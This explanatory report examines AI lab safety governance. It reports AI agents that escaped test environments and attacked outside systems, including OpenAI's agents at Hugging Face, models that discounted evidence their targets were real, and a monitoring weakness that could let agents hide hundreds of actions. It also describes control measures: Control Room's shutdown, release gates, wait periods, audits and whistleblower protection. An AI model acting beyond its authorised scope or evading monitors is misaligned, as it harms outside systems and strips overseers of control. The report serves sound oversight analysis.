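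Named security researchers outside the company describe a similar reception. In July, the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey called the lengths Hacktron's researchers had gone to "pretty sad", though he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, the non-profit Objective-See Foundation reported a fault that could expose a user's private chats. Its analyst Patrick Wardle said the report languished until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. OpenAI fixed the fault and paid $500.

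These cases make the employees' account more believable, but they also show that persistence could work. An employee whose job depends on the executives may be less able to keep pressing than someone with friends at the company and a public reputation.

From May to July, staff repeatedly found agents misusing the same system, and tests continued. This resembles the normalisation of deviance at NASA. But the leaders who dealt with the July outage can't have come to regard the message board as normal, because they didn't know about it. In their case, the failure was that information about earlier problems hadn't reached them.

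### Test incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic attributes its own incidents to a technical mistake. Its September assessment covered four cases in which models acted without authorisation against real systems during security tests. *AI safety warnings put the pace of development under scrutiny* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that a testing partner had misconfigured the test environments, leaving them connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, and said they discounted evidence that the systems were real. These are the company's own findings, and it has asked METR to investigate independently.

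Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge, according to The New York Times. The newspaper doesn't give the causes, and it reports no ignored staff warnings at Google, Meta or Anthropic. It links OpenAI to about a dozen known incidents, more than any other company, though a company that searches its records more thoroughly will also find more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the newspaper that the problem was in some sense specific to OpenAI, but that other companies were not much better.

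The misconfiguration explains how the agents got out, and the ignored warning may explain why nobody was watching. OpenAI's technical report attributes the attack to previously unknown software faults, impossible test questions and very persistent models. Without the two employees' emails, the attack would look much more like the technical failure that Anthropic describes. Staff at the other companies may have given no such warning, or their warnings may never have reached a reporter.

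## Measures meant to keep safety rules in force under deadline pressure

The two OpenAI employees who wanted better monitoring could only ask for it, and executives could reply that the tests had to move quickly. Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced checks that a team can't skip for lack of time, and both have let outsiders in to look for problems. Most of these measures are only months old, so the evidence that they work comes mainly from the companies or from other industries.

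### Gates that a hurried team can't open

A release gate is a check that a team has to pass before its work can continue. If the engineer in the earlier examples can't launch without running the test, she gains nothing by skipping it, and the company no longer has to rely on her fear of dismissal.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's own staff, and another before release. The company also requires safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a piece of work is safe enough to go ahead. During research, it relies mostly on isolating and monitoring the model because it can't yet be confident how the model will behave.

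OpenAI announced a system called Control Room on 9 November that enforces some safety rules. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Control Room gives each job a researcher starts an identification number. The job sends this number with every request for model output, and the inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks whether the job may continue. Any job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case. After someone orders a job to stop, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, the engines refuse every request.

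OpenAI put the check in the engines, which many jobs share, rather than in the code for each job. Researchers write that code themselves and often change it, so they could easily leave the check out. A researcher might still run a model outside the system, and The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the company constantly looks for such runs.

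OpenAI also expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In June, the on-call staff traced an alert to the agents' message board and advised that the test need not stop. If the new rule had covered that alert, they would have needed evidence that it was a false alarm to keep the test running.

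OpenAI says one of its monitors caught the agent that reached an outside chatbot in September. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that the company then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. This suggests OpenAI now acts on alerts, but the 35-second shutdown begins only when a person or a monitor decides to stop a job. In July, OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems before anyone at OpenAI noticed, so a faster switch alone wouldn't have helped. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI has published no independent tests of Control Room, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.

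Control Room can confirm that a job has an approved safety case, but not that the case is any good. Suppose a reviewer has two hours a week for each of 20 safety cases. If the number of cases doubles before a launch, she has one hour for each, and the teams waiting for approval want her to hurry. Requiring approval has then moved the deadline pressure from the engineers to her. The pressure can also move up to executives, since OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

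### A fixed wait before models help build their successors

Anthropic is trying out a fixed waiting period, which staff can't shorten by working faster, for models more capable than any before them. For 14 days after it finishes training such a model, the company won't use it for research meant to make the next generation more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that staff can still use the model for safety and security research during the wait, once they have confirmed that it is safe to use internally.

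Suppose other researchers must wait 15 days before using a new model, and testers need ten days to examine it. Without the wait, finishing the tests in five days would let the researchers start five days sooner. With the wait, rushing doesn't let anyone start sooner, so the testers can take all ten days. If they need 20 days, though, the pressure to rush returns on day 15, when the wait ends.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei recommends a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. He argues that even a short delay keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait. A longer wait could matter for testing, because testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months, well past the end of a 14-day wait.

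Staff also have to decide which research counts as safety work. A better method for finding a model's mistakes may also make the next model more capable, and a team in a hurry has a reason to call its project safety research. The wait restricts research, not sales, so it doesn't help a tester whose deadline is a product launch. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company could drop the wait without breaking a promise if a rival gets ahead.

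### Outside reviews of whether a company follows its rules

Punishment deters people mainly when they expect to get caught, and a company can raise that expectation by having outsiders check its work. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that AI companies pay an independent reviewer to check whether they follow their own frameworks. The reviewer would not assess whether the frameworks are strict enough.

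The proposed reviews range from minimal to comprehensive. In the minimal version, an accounting firm looks at public documents and organisation charts, and the company announces only that the review took place. In the comprehensive version, accountants and AI experts turn the company's safety framework into a list of specific controls, then check each one against internal reports, staff interviews and the company's technical systems. The company publishes a summary and delays some of its work until it complies in key areas.

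Homewood and colleagues suggest mixed teams because no single kind of firm has all the necessary skills. The big accounting firms know how to check compliance and protect secrets but know little about frontier models. METR and Apollo know the models but had never done a compliance review when the proposal appeared. METR also employed at least one of the authors, so the proposal could bring it work.

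The paper cites research from other fields showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. In the earlier example, the engineer's 5% chance of punishment depended partly on a 50% chance that someone would notice the missing test and a 50% chance that they would trace it to her. If a reviewer raised both of those chances to 90%, her chance of punishment would rise to about 16%, enough to make her run the test.

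However, even the comprehensive review happens only once a year. At the pace of launches during Robinson's time at OpenAI, an annual review would cover three or four launches at once, and by then staff would already have their bonuses. The paper also lists reviews triggered by particular events, and a review before each major launch would catch a missing test while the company could still run it.

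Reviewers may also go easy on a company that pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a two-year field experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor, as an AI company does when it hires its own reviewers. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

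Employees may not tell reviewers the truth. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves because they fear retaliation or doubt that anything will change. A review may therefore find the fewest problems at the company where staff are most afraid. One study that Homewood and colleagues cite found that people may act dishonestly as a group when they share a reward, and a launch that raises the share price rewards almost everyone at the company. Some staff may also worry that talking to a reviewer breaches their confidentiality agreements.

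The paper recommends anonymous surveys, private interviews and clear instructions on what staff may share. But if only three people ran a test, their manager can probably guess which one described it. Still, the paper cites evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. By the time of the proposal, only Anthropic and G42 had committed to compliance reviews.

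### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Evaluators who are there all year could notice that a test was rushed before the model is launched.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with the evaluator METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. METR is the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). At the lowest level, groups such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval before publishing.

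OpenAI had already run a three-week pilot, starting on 21 July, the day it announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

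In November, OpenAI signed its agreements with four assessors. California had just sued the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and that OpenAI's culture put growth and fast development ahead of safety. The most detailed published terms are Apollo's, which thezvi quotes.

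| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Two | Six, for four months |
| Talking to staff | As colleagues would, except about customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Some technical staff | Approved staff, and others if OpenAI is involved |
| Publishing | Its own assessments, without approval | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Two reports |
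| What the company can remove | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Can evaluators discuss the removals? | Yes, and say whether they were justified | Not independently | Yes, and explain how they affect the conclusions |

Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that her team rushed a test and left no record, OpenAI can keep this out of the report by declining to confirm it, though Apollo can disclose the refusal. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Under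 these terms, assessors might never learn of a warning like the one two employees sent executives in the spring.

ITPro describes four assignments for OpenAI's assessors, and none is to check whether staff follow the Preparedness Framework. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look at alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement-learning run.

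METR's role at Anthropic comes closer, because it can publish assessments of the company's safety practices as well as its models. By early November, METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but these examined the company's arguments about risk. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an earlier report, and the second took account of changes it expected in the public text. That suggests outside reviewers can help correct a company's account of its risks, though this is different from finding a test the company skipped.

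Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says such a team can't audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. Anthropic has nearly 900 employees for each evaluator. A small team can still deter shortcuts if staff can't predict which files it will read.

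### Reporting channels and legal protection

An employee who sees a colleague skip a test knows more about it than an outside evaluator does, but she will report it only if she expects the company to act and not to punish her. Companies have slowly become more open about the protections they promise whistleblowers. When the Future of Life Institute published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2025, OpenAI was the only one of the seven graded companies that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and it had done so after the scandal over the terms it imposed on departing employees.

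Anthropic has since published its own expanded policy, and the 2026 index rated Meta's policy as reasonable in quality. The policies differ in how they handle complaints about powerful people. Anthropic lets staff bypass the Responsible Scaling Officer, while Meta's non-disparagement agreement could discourage employees from raising a concern outside the company if managers ignore it. OpenAI's policy offers an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation, but neither helps much if executives hear the concern and go ahead anyway.

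California's SB 53 gives some of these promises legal force. It protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to address it. They need reasonable grounds to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its work creates a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths. The law also requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a tester who reports that her company skipped a test its framework requires should be protected.

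A product engineer who sees the same thing may fall outside SB 53 because managing such risks isn't her job, although California's general whistleblower law may protect her. SB 53 also doesn't include journalists or outside assessors among the people staff can report to. If only an unpublished working rule required the skipped test, even the tester is protected only if the danger is catastrophic.

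SB 53 also requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel and to send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report. The updates address employees' doubts about whether speaking up has any effect, because employees who hear nothing tend to assume that nothing is happening. However, a developer could report only that the investigation is continuing.

The European Union's whistleblower directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as current employees. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It requires companies to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. It also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent.

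However, the directive protects reports about breaches of the law, and a company's own rules can be stricter than the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary for the EU, says the company's internal practices sometimes go beyond current legal requirements. The directive may not cover an employee who reports a breach of one of those stricter practices.

### Forgiving mistakes and punishing recklessness

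The person who ran a faulty test is the most likely to know about the fault, but she may keep quiet if she could lose her job for admitting it. Airlines and hospitals have tried to solve this with a "just culture", an idea the psychologist James Reason popularised in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). The employer forgives honest mistakes, punishes reckless breaches, and tells staff beforehand how it distinguishes the two.

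David Marx, who adapted the idea for hospitals, added at-risk behaviour, in which someone takes a shortcut, either not recognising the danger or believing that it is justified. He recommends coaching that person and removing whatever made the shortcut attractive. Unknowingly testing an old version of a model is a mistake, and inventing results for a test that was never run is reckless. Many deadline shortcuts probably fall between the two, such as when a team runs five of the twenty required tests because every team does so before a launch.

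Denmark provides some evidence that people report more problems when they don't risk punishment. In 2001 it changed its law to let air traffic controllers report their own errors confidentially and without being punished. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an aviation safety working group, controllers had previously reported at most 15 cases a year of aircraft coming too close together. In the first year under the new law, they reported between 40 and 50. The actual number of cases had presumably not tripled, so controllers had probably left many earlier ones unreported.

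A policy of forgiving honest mistakes encourages staff to report them, but it conflicts with strict punishment. Suppose a laboratory's staff make 90 honest testing mistakes and commit 10 deliberate breaches a year. If the company punishes everyone, staff might report only 10 of the mistakes. If it forgives mistakes, they might report 60, and the company could repeat 50 more faulty tests. But if half the deliberate offenders then persuade their managers that they made a mistake, the threat of punishment for deliberate breaches is halved.

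James Reason suggests asking whether someone else with the same training would have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing the individual won't fix much. But under a launch deadline, this test might excuse nearly everyone, including people who knew they were breaking the rule. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues in *Just Culture* (2007) that who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters more than where it is drawn. If the manager who set the launch date decides whether a shortcut was reckless, she is also judging her own schedule.

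A just culture requires an employer to forgive good-faith mistakes and to tell staff in advance what conduct is unacceptable. OpenAI has said it is extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes, but the researchers it dismissed in October complained that they had to guess what conduct was unacceptable.

### Whether staff think safety comes first

Staff at two companies with the same written rules can have different ideas about what to do when a test threatens a launch. Researchers use the term "safety climate" for employees' shared view of how much their employer really values safety. They usually measure it by asking employees questions such as whether their supervisor ignores safety rules when work falls behind schedule.

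*Workplace Safety* (Christian and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis of studies from many industries. Group climate is the average view within a team, while individual climate is each employee's own view. The correlations below are rounded.

| | Correlation with safe behaviour | Correlation with accidents and injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Group safety climate | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Individual safety climate | 0.5 | −0.1 |

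Safety knowledge and motivation had slightly stronger links to safe behaviour, at about 0.6. All of these links are stronger than the 0.33 that Trang and Brendel found between the certainty of formal punishment and compliance with computer-security rules. The studies covered different workers and rules, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the priorities people see around them matter at least as much as the threat of punishment.

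Accidents may also shape an organisation's safety climate. Beus and colleagues found in a 2010 meta-analysis that past injuries predicted safety climate slightly better than safety climate predicted later injuries. Dov Zohar tested the causal link more directly in an experiment published in 2002. Some supervisors at a maintenance centre received weekly feedback on how often they talked to their workers about safety, and their own managers saw the same figures. Minor injuries fell and earplug use rose in those supervisors' teams, while neither changed in the other teams.

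An AI company could copy this measure cheaply by asking testers each week whether their manager had put safety or the schedule first, and showing the answers to the manager's boss. That would reach the product heads and executives who set the dates, and who are usually unaffected by penalties for engineers. It could fail if managers learned to talk about safety without moving any deadlines, or if testers doubted that their answers were anonymous. The factory evidence also concerns workers protecting their own bodies, whereas AI developers mostly protect strangers.

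### Cost, delay, box-ticking and secrecy

OpenAI's stricter rules for research systems have delayed its work and raised its costs. Monitoring needs extra computing power, and Help Net Security reports that many jobs had to wait for safer systems in August. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff had to pause their work for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

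Such delays can also hold up safety research, because safety researchers need to run models too. OpenAI reduced this problem by moving the researchers' work to the secure systems first. Smaller companies may find outside reviews harder to afford because some of the costs are fixed. Homewood and colleagues suggest that these companies start with a minimal review, but a minimal review is the least likely kind to find a skipped test.

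Vague rules make box-ticking easier, because a reviewer can approve almost anything if a framework promises "appropriate" testing. Homewood and colleagues recommend that companies promise specific actions under specific conditions, such as consulting outside experts whenever a model reaches a certain score. Precise rules can also fail, because a team can meet the exact wording with a test that reveals little. thezvi doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that would be hard for a determined company to game.

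Protecting company secrets is the hardest of these problems, because any outsider who can see how a company tests its models might leak confidential information. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend recording which files reviewers open and limiting each reviewer to the files they need. OpenAI took similar precautions in its pilot by accompanying the evaluators on site and requiring them to use its own devices, which never left the premises.

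Limits on access can also hide information an evaluator needs. Anthropic withholds some details of its models' architecture from METR, understandably, since rivals could copy them. But the leak that led to OpenAI's October dismissals was about a design that reportedly made Astra's reasoning harder to read. An evaluator who can't see such a design has to infer its effects from the model's behaviour, which takes longer and may not be possible before launch.
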